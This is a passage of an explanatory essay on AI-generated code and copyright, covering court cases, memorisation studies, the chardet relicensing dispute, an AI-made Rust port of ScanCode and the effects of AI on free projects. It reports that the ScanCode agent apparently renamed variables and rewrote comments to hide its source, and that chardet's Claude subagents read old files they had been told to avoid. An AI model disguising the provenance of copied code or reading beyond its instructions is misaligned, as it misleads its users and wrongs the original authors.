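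In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main complaint about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because the weights did not store the photographs, but later gave Getty permission to appeal that ruling.

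The evidence explains much of the difference between the GEMA and Getty rulings. GEMA could show the court that the model reproduced its lyrics, while Getty did not claim that the weights contained its pictures. A programmer who sued in Munich would have a reasonable chance if a simple prompt produced a long stretch of their own code, but little chance if they could show only that the code was in the training data.

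### How often models repeat code

How many programmers could produce such evidence depends on the rate of memorisation, and researchers have measured it in different ways:

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* | Gave GPT-J the start of a training passage and checked for an exact continuation | The model had memorised at least 1% of its training data, which mixed code with other text |
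| Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* | Tried to extract training samples that looked extractable from CodeGen, a code model with 16 billion parameters | 47% of those samples |
| Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), *LiCoEval* | Asked 14 models to write functions and compared the answers with published free code | 0.88% to 2.01% of answers from the leading models were strikingly similar |

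The 47% comes from samples that the researchers picked because they were likely to work, as a programmer's lawyer would, so it does not mean that the model could recite half of its training data. *LiCoEval* is closer to daily use because it gave the models a description of a function. It counted only similarities too close to be coincidence. At a rate of 1%, a company whose agents wrote 100,000 functions would ship about 1,000 that closely matched someone else's. The true number could be well below that, since *LiCoEval* used functions that already existed in free projects.

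*LiCoEval* also tested whether the models could identify the licence of the code they had repeated. Most couldn't do so accurately, and they did worst with copyleft code. So even a customer who wants to follow the GPL can't rely on the model to identify the code it covers.

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Carlini and colleagues and Al-Kaswan's team both found that larger models memorise more, which suggests that today's models could memorise even more. But companies now remove more duplicates from their training data, and some check answers against public code before showing them. In one example from the forum post about Linux 1.0, GPT-4o, a large commercial model, appeared to continue a file from the current Linux kernel. Sag would give such examples less weight if ordinary users never see anything similar, since the brief argues in one heading that courts should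 judge outputs "under realistic conditions".

The licence is easier to apply to protected code that a model repeats than to the model's weights. Suppose again that the `shorten` function from the first section is long enough to protect. If a model sends a customer a near-exact copy, the customer has received GPL code without its notice or its licence. Running the model on the company's server makes no difference, because version 3 of the GPL exempts interaction over a network only when no copy is transferred.

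### Doe v. GitHub

The one major US case about free code has left most of these questions undecided. In 2022 several programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over the coding tools Copilot and Codex. They did not claim ordinary copyright infringement, so the courts have not had to decide whether the training was fair use. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that the trial judge dismissed most of their claims in May 2023.

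The programmers' main remaining argument was that Copilot sometimes repeated their code without information such as the author's name or licence terms. US law forbids people to intentionally remove this information from a copyrighted work. The trial judge dismissed the claim because he thought the law applied only to identical copies, and the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot was likely to produce identical copies of their code. Courts elsewhere had disagreed about whether a copy must be identical, and the judge let the programmers appeal before the rest of the case was over.

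On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the programmers, focusing on the word "remove". Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than taking a notice off an existing copy. This reasoning seems to apply even when the new work is identical to the old, so winning the argument about identical copies would not have saved the claim. The programmers did persuade the court that their risk of injury was substantial enough for them to sue.

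The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls it a win for programmers because it stops a narrow rule from becoming a new source of liability. For programmers who release code under the MIT licence, which asks for little more than credit, the decision closes what had looked like the most direct way to enforce that condition in court in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

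The programmers also tried to argue that the companies had removed notices earlier, while preparing the training data. Miller declined to consider this argument because they had raised it too late, so another plaintiff could still try it. The argument fits the word "remove" much better, since a company that strips the comments from a file takes the notice off an existing copy. But the plaintiff would need to know how the company prepared its data, which few companies disclose.

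Two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal and are still before the trial court. A contract can bind people even where copyright law would let them copy, so these claims might succeed even if fair use defeats an infringement claim. The GPL is badly suited to a contract claim, because people can run a GPL program without accepting the licence. A company that only trained on the code can argue it never agreed to the terms.

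## Whether an AI rewrite infringes the original

The programmers who sued GitHub complained that a model had repeated passages of code. When someone uses a model to replace a whole program, the main question is whether the new program is a derivative work of the old one. The best-documented example is chardet, because its maintainer published the transcripts of the sessions in which Claude wrote the new version.

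### Chardet from 2006 to 2026

Chardet detects which character encoding a text uses, so that a program can show "é" instead of two stray symbols. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by translating a Mozilla library into Python, and it inherited the LGPL from Mozilla's code. Pilgrim withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet in his spare time since 2012. It now has more than 130 million downloads a month.

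In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, the modules that come with every copy of Python, but its licence, the LGPL, ruled it out. Blanchard couldn't change the licence because much of the code wasn't his. Corbet recounts that Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would relicense chardet if he could.

On 2 March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence and called it a "ground-up" rewrite. It had taken five days with Claude, and he thinks it would have taken him months alone. The new version kept the old name and public interface, so other programs could switch to it without changes.

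Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and said the maintainers had no right to relicense the project. He argued that they had "ample exposure" to the LGPL code and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard agreed that this was not a clean room, but replied that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code isn't a derivative work, and that he could show it wasn't by measuring the result. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quotes both men and finds both sets of arguments credible, but leans towards Blanchard's side.

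Neither man has backed down. Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't even require users to keep a notice. Hatta knew of no lawsuit as of June. Beasley (2026), who packages chardet for the Linux distribution Fedora, said Fedora could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while, and expected more such cases. In *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, Feldroy (2026) describes removing chardet from another library and writing a replacement after running into the dispute.

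### What Claude read

Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code. On the first day, a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for a side task, tried twice to list the folders that held it, and he refused permission both times. But his log shows that Claude did read some old files, partly because he asked it to:

| Date | Old files | Who chose to read them | What the new version took |
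|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard | Character substitutions, and which languages use which encodings |
| 26 February | `__init__.py` | Claude, while preparing a speed comparison | Names and types of parameters |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py` | Claude's subagents | A threshold, a table of encoding names and some default behaviour |

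The last entry is the most serious. Claude had all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py`, including design features that come from Mozilla, available while writing code that let the new version accept the old version's settings. In Blanchard's favour, Claude had finished the encoding detection code two days earlier, and the log shows no access to the old files that did that job.

In his first, less complete reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard said that he had started in an empty repository with "no access to the old source tree", but Claude could still fetch old files from GitHub. Willison noticed the use of `charsets.py` within days because the project's published plan mentioned it.

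Blanchard also says he wrote most of what Claude read. He cites git blame, a tool that shows who last changed each line, which attributes 510 of the 567 lines to him. But anyone who renames a variable in a line Pilgrim wrote is credited with the whole line, so the count can overstate Blanchard's share. The tool also attributes no line of version 7.0.0 to Pilgrim, which rules out pasted code but not borrowed structure.

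### What the published figures measure

Blanchard's main evidence comes from JPlag, a program that universities use to detect plagiarism. JPlag reduces source code to a sequence of tokens, ignoring names and layout, and looks for runs that two programs share. In versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, it found three shared runs totaling 47 tokens. One was a block of import statements, one was ordinary code for reading command-line options, and the third was a false match.

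Those 47 tokens make up 1.3% of version 7.0.0, the smaller program, and JPlag calls this percentage the maximum similarity. The average similarity is 0.04% because it measures the matches against both programs together, and version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, most of them generated tables. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker gives the similarity as less than 1.3%, which is consistent with the 1.29% that Blanchard first published.

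The maximum similarity is a better guide than the average. Versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 had an average similarity of 3.3%, even though the detection code was unchanged and Blanchard considers 6.0.0 a derivative. Their maximum similarity was 80%.

The speed figures also vary. A reader's comment under Corbet's article cites the release notes as saying the new version is thirty times faster than version 6, while Blanchard's later post gives both 41 times and "almost 50x". Version 6.0.0 was unusually slow, handling 11 files a second compared with 55 for version 5.2.0. If the figure of 41 is a comparison with 6.0.0, the new version handles about 450 files a second, roughly eight times as many as 5.2.0. The improvement shows that Blanchard wanted more than a new licence, but a faster program can still be a derivative work.

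### Why a low score proves little

Corbet gives a reason to distrust similarity scores. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, the two versions would share very little text, yet most people would agree that the Lisp version came from the original.

Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested this within a single language in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. They asked three coding agents to rewrite six copyleft Python projects from scratch, three times each, with the original code left in the agent's folder. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity on JPlag, and six scored below 5%. So an agent can produce a rewrite with a low score even when it has access to the original.

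The scores also depended heavily on chance. Three runs of Claude on the same project, with the same instructions, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every pairing of agent and project, at least one of the three runs scored under 25%. Anyone who wants a low score can therefore run the agent a few times and publish the lowest-scoring result, and readers would have no way of knowing about the other runs.

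The researchers also looked for other traces of the original, such as the outside libraries it used and its unusual constants. The rewrites kept about half of these, far more than unrelated programs shared. But programs that one of the researchers had written separately for the same jobs contained about as many, so most of the traces came from the task. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the study because the researcher wrote only one such program per project and had read the originals.

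A high score is still good evidence of copying. Chardet's 1.3% is in the range Moumoula and colleagues found between unrelated projects, but so were 22 of the 54 rewrites. Most of their projects mainly call machine-learning libraries, whereas chardet's value is in its own algorithms, so a rewrite of chardet might behave differently.

### The test from Computer Associates v. Altai

In the United States, someone who claims infringement has to prove that the other side copied the work and that the copied material included protected expression. Many courts decide the second point with a method from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 appeals decision with facts close to chardet's. Altai hired a programmer from Computer Associates, who put some of that company's code into an Altai product. When Altai found out, it had other programmers rewrite the copied parts and kept the first programmer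 away from the work. It sold the new version under the old name. The court held that the first version infringed and the rewrite did not.

Applied to chardet, the test has four steps:

1. **Access.** The claimant can show that the other side had a chance to copy. Blanchard had spent more than a decade with the old code, and Claude had read some of it, so Pilgrim would win this step easily.
2. **Abstraction.** The court describes the program at several levels, from its overall purpose down to single lines. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own confidence score. Version 7 sends the text through 12 stages in order, and each stage either gives an answer or narrows the choice.
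3. **Filtration.** The court removes whatever copyright doesn't protect. That includes the idea of using letter frequencies, facts about encodings, and code that efficiency or compatibility dictates. Blanchard says that Google, IBM and a Firefox developer arrived at the same basic techniques in their own detectors, which suggests that the task calls for them.
4. **Comparison.** The court compares what is left. Blanchard's second tool, Copydetect, found two overlaps of substance in the main detector class. Both versions count null bytes to recognise one family of encodings, and both have a table of equivalent encodings. Neither seems to contain much protected expression.

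On this evidence, Chardet 7 probably doesn't infringe. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the GPL, reached a similar view because nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one. Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right. The Build's *You never actually own a project* sides with Pilgrim and argues that nothing Blanchard did with Claude gave him the right to relicense chardet.

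Pilgrim's point about exposure makes it easier to infer copying, but it can't replace comparing the two programs. Altai could point to a different program and to programmers who hadn't seen the original, while Blanchard can point only to the program. He also chose the measurements, and an expert working for Pilgrim might find structural similarities that they didn't detect.

Courts seem willing to apply ordinary copyright tests to AI output. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a New York judge dismissed an artist's claim over allegedly AI-made covers because the artist hadn't shown substantial similarity.

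### Interfaces and behaviour

Chardet 7 deliberately copies one part of the old program, its public interface. Other programs call functions such as `detect` by name, so a replacement has to use the same names. *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a US Supreme Court case, involved the same kind of copying on a much larger scale. Google had copied about 11,500 lines that named and organised Java's functions, and had written its own code to carry them out. The court didn't decide whether copyright protected those lines, because it found that Google had made fair use of them.

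That helps Blanchard, whose interface is tiny by comparison. But Google used the lines to build a new platform for phones, while chardet 7 does the same job as chardet 6, so a judge might find Blanchard's use less transformative.

SAS Institute sells statistics software with its own programming language. Without seeing SAS's source code, World Programming wrote a rival that ran programs written in that language. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's highest court held that the copyright in a program doesn't protect its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files.

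JIPLP's *Reverse engineering and copyright in programming languages and data file formats* (2013) explains that World Programming did lose on one point in England, because its manual infringed the copyright in SAS's manuals. An AI rewrite can infringe in the same way if the agent copies the original's documentation along with its behaviour.

In the United States, SAS lost its copyright claim because it didn't show what was left to protect after filtration, the step that excludes elements copyright doesn't cover. An appeals court upheld that result in 2023. A free software author who challenges an AI rewrite could also have to identify specific expression that remains protected after filtration.

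### Can a trained model work in a clean room?

A model trained on the original can't do clean-room work in the strict sense. It may still write code that doesn't infringe, but whoever publishes that code has to show this from the code itself.

Blanchard tested how well Claude could describe chardet without looking anything up. It explained in detail how the old detectors worked, including the tables they used to reject impossible byte sequences. It also got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several detectors and made up names for values that are unnamed in the source. Claude could therefore describe the design well but couldn't reliably reproduce the code. This doesn't settle whether a rewrite infringes, because copyright can protect a program's structure even when no line is the same.

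Telling a model not to copy is a weak safeguard. Moumoula and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 generated more than 70,000 Java methods and asking it not to copy had no reliable effect. They recommend keeping the prompts, the logs and a record of what was in the agent's folder, since they could tell only from these records that their agents had access to the originals. Phoenix Technologies also carefully documented its clean-room version of the IBM BIOS, according to Communications of the ACM.

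Records of the session can't show what was in the training data. A stricter project could use a model trained only on known data that excludes the original, or one that is older than the program it is copying. Such a model would usually be less capable, but its only information about the program would be the description it was given, which is the purpose of a clean room.

The training problem is much smaller for closed software, because most of its source code was never public. A model can't have memorised the code of the current Photoshop unless someone leaked it, though it may have seen the first version, which Adobe allowed the Computer History Museum to publish in 2013. An AI clean room is therefore easier to defend when copying a closed program than a free one.

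### The Rust port of ScanCode

ScanCode finds licences and copyright notices in code. In early 2026 an AI agent ported it from Python to Rust. In *An AI agent ported our codebase from Python to Rust*, ScanCode's lead maintainer, Philippe Ombredanne, calls the port a mechanical translation. The port's developers present it as an independent rewrite inspired by ScanCode.

According to Ombredanne, the agent first tried an existing Rust library for detecting licences. When the results didn't match ScanCode's, the agent began to copy ScanCode more closely, using its large test suite as a guide. The finished port has the same core algorithms and code organisation as ScanCode. Ombredanne also found evidence that the agent had renamed variables and rewritten comments to make the code look less like its source.

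If this account is right, the port is probably a derivative work. The filtration step would exclude the algorithms themselves, but the way ScanCode organises and expresses them could remain. Renaming the variables wouldn't change that, just as renaming the characters wouldn't make a translated novel original.

The port's developers could have avoided most of this trouble with little effort. ScanCode uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows a translation into Rust, even for a closed product. Ombredanne says the developers removed copyright headers, didn't mark their changes, left out the required notice file and used the ScanCode name without permission. After the maintainers complained, the developers partly corrected the problems with the notice file and the name, but not the other two.

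After *Doe v. GitHub*, ScanCode's developers would find it hard to challenge the missing headers under the US rule against removing copyright information, at least in the western states. But they don't need that rule, because distributing a derivative work without meeting the licence's conditions is ordinary copyright infringement.

### Malus and its two agents

Malus uses one agent to read the original package and write a specification, and a second to write new code from that specification. It charges one cent per kilobyte, and 404 Media reported that it was profitable and had made "probably hundreds" of dollars. Meredith Rose, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told 404 Media that this kind of copying seems to be lawful, but she stressed that courts accepted clean-room copying when it took a great deal of human work.

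The second agent doesn't see the original during the job, but it may have learned it in training. The specification can also pass on protected material. If it requires only that a function shorten file names to a given width, the second agent has to work out how, but a specification that lists every internal function and the order in which they call each other passes on much of the program's structure.

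| | chardet 7 | ScanCode port | Malus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original licence | LGPL | Apache 2.0 | Varies by package |
| What the agent worked from | Blanchard's requirements and some old files | The Python source and its tests | Another agent's specification |
| Structure of the result | Very different, according to Blanchard | Much the same, according to ScanCode's maintainers | Depends on the package and the specification |
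| Likely outcome under the *Altai* test | No infringement | Derivative work, in breach of its licence | Different for each package |

For many small packages, Malus is probably safe because they contain little protected expression to begin with.

### Clones and ports of closed programs

The same copyright test applies when the original is closed source. If ArtCraft's developers kept to their clean-room policy, they never had access to Adobe's source code, and a court would exclude most of what they imitated at the filtration step. In *Lotus v. Borland*, a US appeals court held in 1995 that even a spreadsheet's menu commands were an unprotected method of operation. Copying icons or help text would still risk infringement.

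All of this depends on the clean-room account, and *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) notes that nobody knows yet whether it would stand up to scrutiny. Guadamuz, who writes about technology law, also asked Claude about its abilities and got a warning that it can't always tell when its code resembles something from its training data. ArtCraft's code could therefore resemble passages from GIMP or Krita, whose developers would then have a better copyright claim than Adobe.

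Decompiled games are in a much weaker position. US courts have allowed people to copy a program temporarily to study how it works. In *Sony v. Connectix*, a company copied the PlayStation's BIOS while developing software that ran PlayStation games on a Mac. The court found this to be fair use because the final product contained none of Sony's code. A matching decompilation, by contrast, is meant to reproduce the publisher's program byte for byte. Studying the game may be lawful, but publishing the result without permission probably isn't. A port that translates decompiled code has the same problem, even if it doesn't match exactly.

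EU law lets a lawful user decompile a program if this is indispensable for making another program work with it, but the user can't then use the results to write a program whose expression is substantially similar. For example, a volunteer could decompile a drawing program to learn how it stores its files, but not to produce a Linux version of it.

Other kinds of law can stop a clone even if its code is entirely new:

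| Source of risk | What it can prevent | Does writing new code help? |
|---|---|---|
| User agreement | Studying the program in ways that the contract forbids | No |
| Law on digital locks | Breaking copy protection to reach the code | No |
| Patent | Using a patented method | Only if the new code works differently |
| Trademark | Using a name or logo that confuses customers | No |

SAS lost on copyright against World Programming, which had cloned its software, but a US appeals court agreed in 2017 that World Programming had broken the terms of the SAS edition it studied, and upheld damages of about $79 million. The European court, however, had held that a contract can't stop a licensed user from observing how a program works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) advises developers that reverse engineering carries more legal risk when they must accept such terms to use the program. Someone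 has to run Photoshop to compare it with PhotoCraft, and that person has probably accepted Adobe's terms.

Patents are harder to guard against, because someone can infringe one without seeing the original program. An agent might independently invent a method that Adobe has already patented for filling a hole in a picture. ArtCraft's Apache licence covers patents held by its own contributors but not Adobe's. Most patents expire 20 years after the application, so cloning Photoshop's older features is safer than cloning its newest ones.

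Trademark law is the easiest to comply with. A developer can choose a different name, as ArtCraft did with PhotoCraft, and still say truthfully that the program opens Photoshop files.

Blanchard kept the name chardet so that existing users would get the faster version automatically. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* objects that the name has separate value and wasn't his to relicense. Meeker replies that after so many years as maintainer, Blanchard may effectively control it. The name probably mattered more to users than any similarity score, because it meant they got the new code without choosing it.

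### Whether anyone owns AI-written code

Even if chardet 7 is not a derivative work, Blanchard may not own it, because US copyright law protects only what a human has created. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that writing prompts isn't enough to make someone the author of the output. People can still own what they add, such as their own text within the output, substantial changes to it, or a creative arrangement of its parts.

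The Supreme Court has since declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a computer scientist wanted to name an AI system as the author of a picture. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) considers it settled that an AI system cannot be an author, but unsettled how much a person must contribute. A court in Colorado may help to answer that second question in the case of Jason Allen, who argues that his extensive prompting of the image generator Midjourney made him the author of a prize-winning picture. The U.S. Copyright Office opposes him in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the case was still undecided in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

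The FSFE finds strong signs that purely AI-generated work has no copyright in the EU either. The United Kingdom and Ireland are exceptions, because their laws can treat the person who arranged for a computer to create a work as its author.

Blanchard wrote the requirements for chardet 7, reviewed the code and asked for changes, but wrote none of the code by hand. On the Copyright Office's view, he may own his design documents but little of the program. This is why he moved to 0BSD, which sets no conditions that he would need copyright to enforce. ArtCraft's agents worked with even less human involvement, at least on FilmCraft, so its MIT and Apache licences may have little legal force.

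If nobody owns a piece of generated code, every licence on it loses its conditions:

| Licence on the generated code | What the publisher can't enforce |
|---|---|
| 0BSD | Nothing is lost, because it has no conditions |
| MIT | The duty to keep the notice |
| GPL | The duty to share source code and keep the same licence |
| Closed licence | The ban on copying and sharing, as far as it rests on copyright |

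The loss is greater for copyleft than for closed software. A closed vendor can keep its source code secret, make customers sign a contract or run the program on its own servers. A GPL project publishes its source to everyone and can enforce its terms only through copyright. If a model writes a whole program and someone releases it under the GPL, a company can take the code, improve it and sell the result as a closed product.

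An AI rewrite can infringe copyright in the original program even though the person who ran the agent owns no copyright in the rewrite. If a rewrite of a GPL program keeps protected parts of the original, the original authors can enforce the GPL on those parts. If it keeps none, nobody can enforce the GPL or any replacement licence. A company that uses AI to rewrite a GPL library to avoid sharing its own code may therefore end up with a library that its rivals can legally copy, if they can get hold of it.

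Most projects will mix human and generated code. If a GPL program includes some AI-written functions, copyright still protects everything its human contributors wrote, and a company that copies the whole program still has to comply with the license. A company could freely take only the generated functions, but it would first need to know which ones they are, and many projects keep no record of that.

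## Whether users, contributors and money leave free projects

A company that lawfully copies a free program gets only its code. People who doubt that clones will displace free projects argue that a project rarely survives because of its code. Users stay because someone fixes the security holes, the program opens their old files, their plug-ins still work and they trust whoever publishes the updates. A clone released a few weeks ago has little of this.

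### What a clone doesn't copy

Much of the work in GIMP's recent releases is maintenance. GIMP (2026) announced version 3.2.6 in September, with several months of bug fixes and security updates. The project thanked Bruno Lopes for taking charge of backporting, which means adapting fixes from the development version to the stable one. Version 3.2.8 followed on 2 November. OpenNET's *Релиз графического редактора GIMP 3.2.8* (2026) lists changes such as better loading of large HEIF photos and better placement of dialog boxes on computers with several monitors. Developers often learn about a misplaced dialog box only when someone with two monitors complains, so a new program needs time and users to reach the same quality.

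Anyone has always been able to copy GIMP's code for free, but copying it hasn't been enough to replace GIMP. In 2019 a group that disliked the program's name released its own version, called Glimpse. The group started with a mature photo editor but had too few people to maintain it, and stopped in 2021. LibreOffice began in 2010 as a copy of OpenOffice.org and overtook it, but in that case many of the original's developers moved to the copy.

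These examples suggest that a clone threatens a free project mainly if it attracts the project's maintainers, or if agents can do their work. ArtCraft's agents do release updates quickly. Popular AI counted new versions of several ArtCraft programs on 12 October alone. That shows agents can respond to bug reports, but not that anyone will still be paying for the agents in five years, when a designer needs to open an old file.

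The maintenance argument is also better at explaining why existing users stay than why new ones come. A student choosing a first photo editor has no old files or favourite plug-ins. A clone could therefore attract newcomers long before it draws anyone who already depends on GIMP, and some of those newcomers would otherwise have become GIMP contributors.

A clone's users might also be people who would never have chosen GIMP. Holwerda (2026) endorses an essay by Aria Salvatrice in *Let’s stop debating the GnuImp Manipulation Program*. Salvatrice thinks GIMP will never win artists over and has left Linux with "an obvious hole in its software offering". On that view, PhotoCraft would mostly fill a gap. ArtCraft's developer, Brandon Thomas, has called other open-source software "broken", according to TechRadar's *Developer who vibe-coded free Adobe clones reveals apps*. But neither Holwerda nor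 Thomas gives figures for how many people avoid the free programs.

### How a project can lose while more people use it

AI can harm free projects even when it doesn't copy them. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés et al., 2026) examines free packages that programmers build into their software. In vibe coding, someone tells an AI agent what they want and writes little or no code by hand. The agent chooses the packages, and the user may never learn which ones it chose. A package can then gain users while its developers get fewer visitors, bug reports and job offers.

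The paper turns this idea into an economic model:

1. A developer pays to write a package before knowing how good it will be. Most packages turn out ordinary and a few turn out excellent.
2. The developer decides whether to share it. Sharing has a fixed cost for packaging, documentation and upkeep, so it is worthwhile only if users bring enough reward. The reward can be money, reputation or a better job.
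3. Each user picks a package and uses it either directly or through an agent. The share who use an agent is v.
4. Agents make packages easier to use. This also makes new packages cheaper to write, because developers build on existing ones.
5. Only direct users bring a reward, so the average reward per user falls to 1 − v of its old level.

In the model, the smaller reward discourages people from writing packages more than cheaper development encourages them. With the paper's preferred values, a 10% cut in the reward reduces the number of packages written by about 12%, while a 10% rise in the productivity of using software increases that number by less than 4%.

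The next table shows the results of the paper's formulas when v = 70%. The middle column covers the short run, in which developers use agents but everyone else still uses packages directly.

| | Only developers use agents | 70% of use goes through agents |
|---|---|---|
| Packages written | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

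Koren and colleagues calculate that agents would make development about 12% cheaper in this case. Developers could then accept an 11% smaller reward and still write as many packages as before, but the reward would fall by 70%. To make up the difference, people who use agents would have to bring developers at least 84% as much as direct users do.

The 70% is an assumption, and some of the other values come from indirect evidence. For example, the paper bases its estimate of how easily people switch between packages on a study of video games and consoles. It says that measuring such quantities properly "remains essential for empirical work". The best direct evidence it cites concerns Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about 25% relative to similar sites whose users had limited access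 to ChatGPT. The comparison makes it likely that ChatGPT caused the fall, but activity on a question-and-answer site is weak evidence about donations or bug fixes.

In *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, Whitacre (2026) objects that the paper confuses open source with one way of earning money from it. He sees open source as a way for a community to develop software, which companies merely subsidise. He also argues that agents let good programmers make contributions they would never have had time for. One of his examples is OpenClaw, a vibe-coded free program that became the 14th most popular project on GitHub within three months.

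OpenClaw's popularity shows that people still want to share code, though its GitHub stars don't indicate who will maintain it. Whitacre's main objection is only partly fair, because the paper's model counts reputation and career prospects as rewards, as well as money. He agrees with the paper that maintainers need new sources of income, and he helps run two funding schemes.

The model has little bearing on GIMP or Krita, because people who paint in Krita use it directly and see its name and donation appeals. The model also doesn't include clones. If its predictions came true, free packages would lose their authors' attention even though no users had left for a clone.

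### Tailwind's documentation and revenue

Koren and colleagues' main example is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, sold ready-made page designs, which customers found while reading the free documentation. In January 2026 its chief executive, Adam Wathan, laid off 75% of the engineering team. Willison (2026) quotes his explanation that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although Tailwind was "more popular than ever". The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning* reports that three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained.

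The drop in visits can't explain all of the lost revenue. If both figures start in early 2023, the company kept 60% of its visits but only 20% of its revenue, so each visit brought in a third of what it had before. Wathan gave several possible reasons in a later interview on Startups for the Rest of Us, *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*. Early 2023 was the company's best period, which makes any later figure look worse. Customers paid once, so income depended on finding new ones, and by then most web developers had heard of Tailwind. Free rivals had appeared, and some people now ask AI for a page design instead of buying one. Wathan thinks AI is a big part of the explanation but not necessarily all of it.

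AI therefore seems to have hurt Tailwind both by reducing the number of people who saw advertisements for its paid designs and by replacing some of those designs. The second effect resembles a copy displacing the original, but it affected the paid designs, while use of the free toolkit kept growing.

Some of the money came back as sponsorship. PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* reports that Vercel, Google AI Studio and several other companies promised sponsorship on 8 January. Wathan says sponsorship now covers the company's expenses, though the company is much smaller than it was. He had struggled to find sponsors until his podcast about the layoffs spread widely, so a lesser-known project would be unlikely to get the same help.

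### More contributions, but fewer from newcomers that projects accept

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, found more proposed changes to free projects, where one would expect fewer if AI were driving contributors away. They collected about 1.2 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and about 800,000 issues (mostly bug reports and requests) from 294 popular projects, covering 2023 to 2025. They used the first two years to forecast 2025 and compared the forecast with what happened.

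Projects received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast. People who contributed only once sent 5.8% more than forecast, but projects accepted these at a rate 18.2% below the forecast. This implies roughly 13% fewer accepted changes from one-time contributors. That could later mean fewer long-term contributors, who usually start with a single small change.

Issues were 8.1% below the forecast, but this result is not reliable evidence that people had stopped reporting bugs. When the researchers pretended that the change had come in January 2024, their method still found a significant effect on issues, though not on pull requests. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in 2025, such as those in the job market for programmers. Its projects are mostly tools for programmers, such as Kubernetes and Grafana, whose users were among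 the first to adopt coding agents.

Nobody appears to have published a similar study of donations, or of downloads of free desktop programs. The research so far therefore covers projects that receive too many poor contributions, and includes little about projects that lose people to a clone.

### Why a decompilation site closed

The clearest case of AI copies discouraging volunteers is among people who reconstruct the source code of old games. The website decomp.dev tracked their progress and hosted tools and files. On 15 October 2026 its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, announced that the site would close because AI had "broken" the community side of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) describes the reasons.

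The site showed how much of each game the volunteers had finished, and Encounter calls watching that number rise "a fun way to stay motivated". Once an agent could raise it in a few hours, the number meant much less, and some people ran agents only to push it up. Others made what Encounter calls "hostile forks" (a fork is a separate version developed from a project's code). They took unfinished work that volunteers had shared, completed it with AI and gave little back. Some also rushed out barely working ports while the volunteers were still working.

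Encounter says AI can speed up decompilation considerably with proper guidance and review. The amount of decompiled code is probably growing, but volunteers are losing some of their reasons to take part. Stallman's argument about closed programs doesn't cover this loss, because he assumed that volunteers write a free program to fill a need or to gain freedom. Many decompilation volunteers also wanted a hard problem and company while they solved it.

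The blog post *Will vibe coding kill open source?* reports Salvatore Sanfilippo's view that AI makes forks more useful, because a maintainer can ask a model to pick out the changes worth taking. That may solve the technical problem, but it wouldn't help a volunteer who feels that a stranger has already done the part they enjoy.

A photo editor such as GIMP is less exposed to this kind of loss because people keep asking for changes to it, whereas a decompiled game is complete when every byte matches. People who fix bugs that interrupt their own work still have that reason to contribute after a clone appears. But some of the pleasure of contributing comes from other people, and any project can lose that. One mentor in Afroz and colleagues' study used to enjoy helping beginners with their first changes, but now feels that "we are doing free work for robots".

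Decomp.dev is only one site, and the account comes from its administrator. Koebler doesn't say how many volunteers left, or whether they stopped or moved elsewhere.

### What GIMP and Krita have reported

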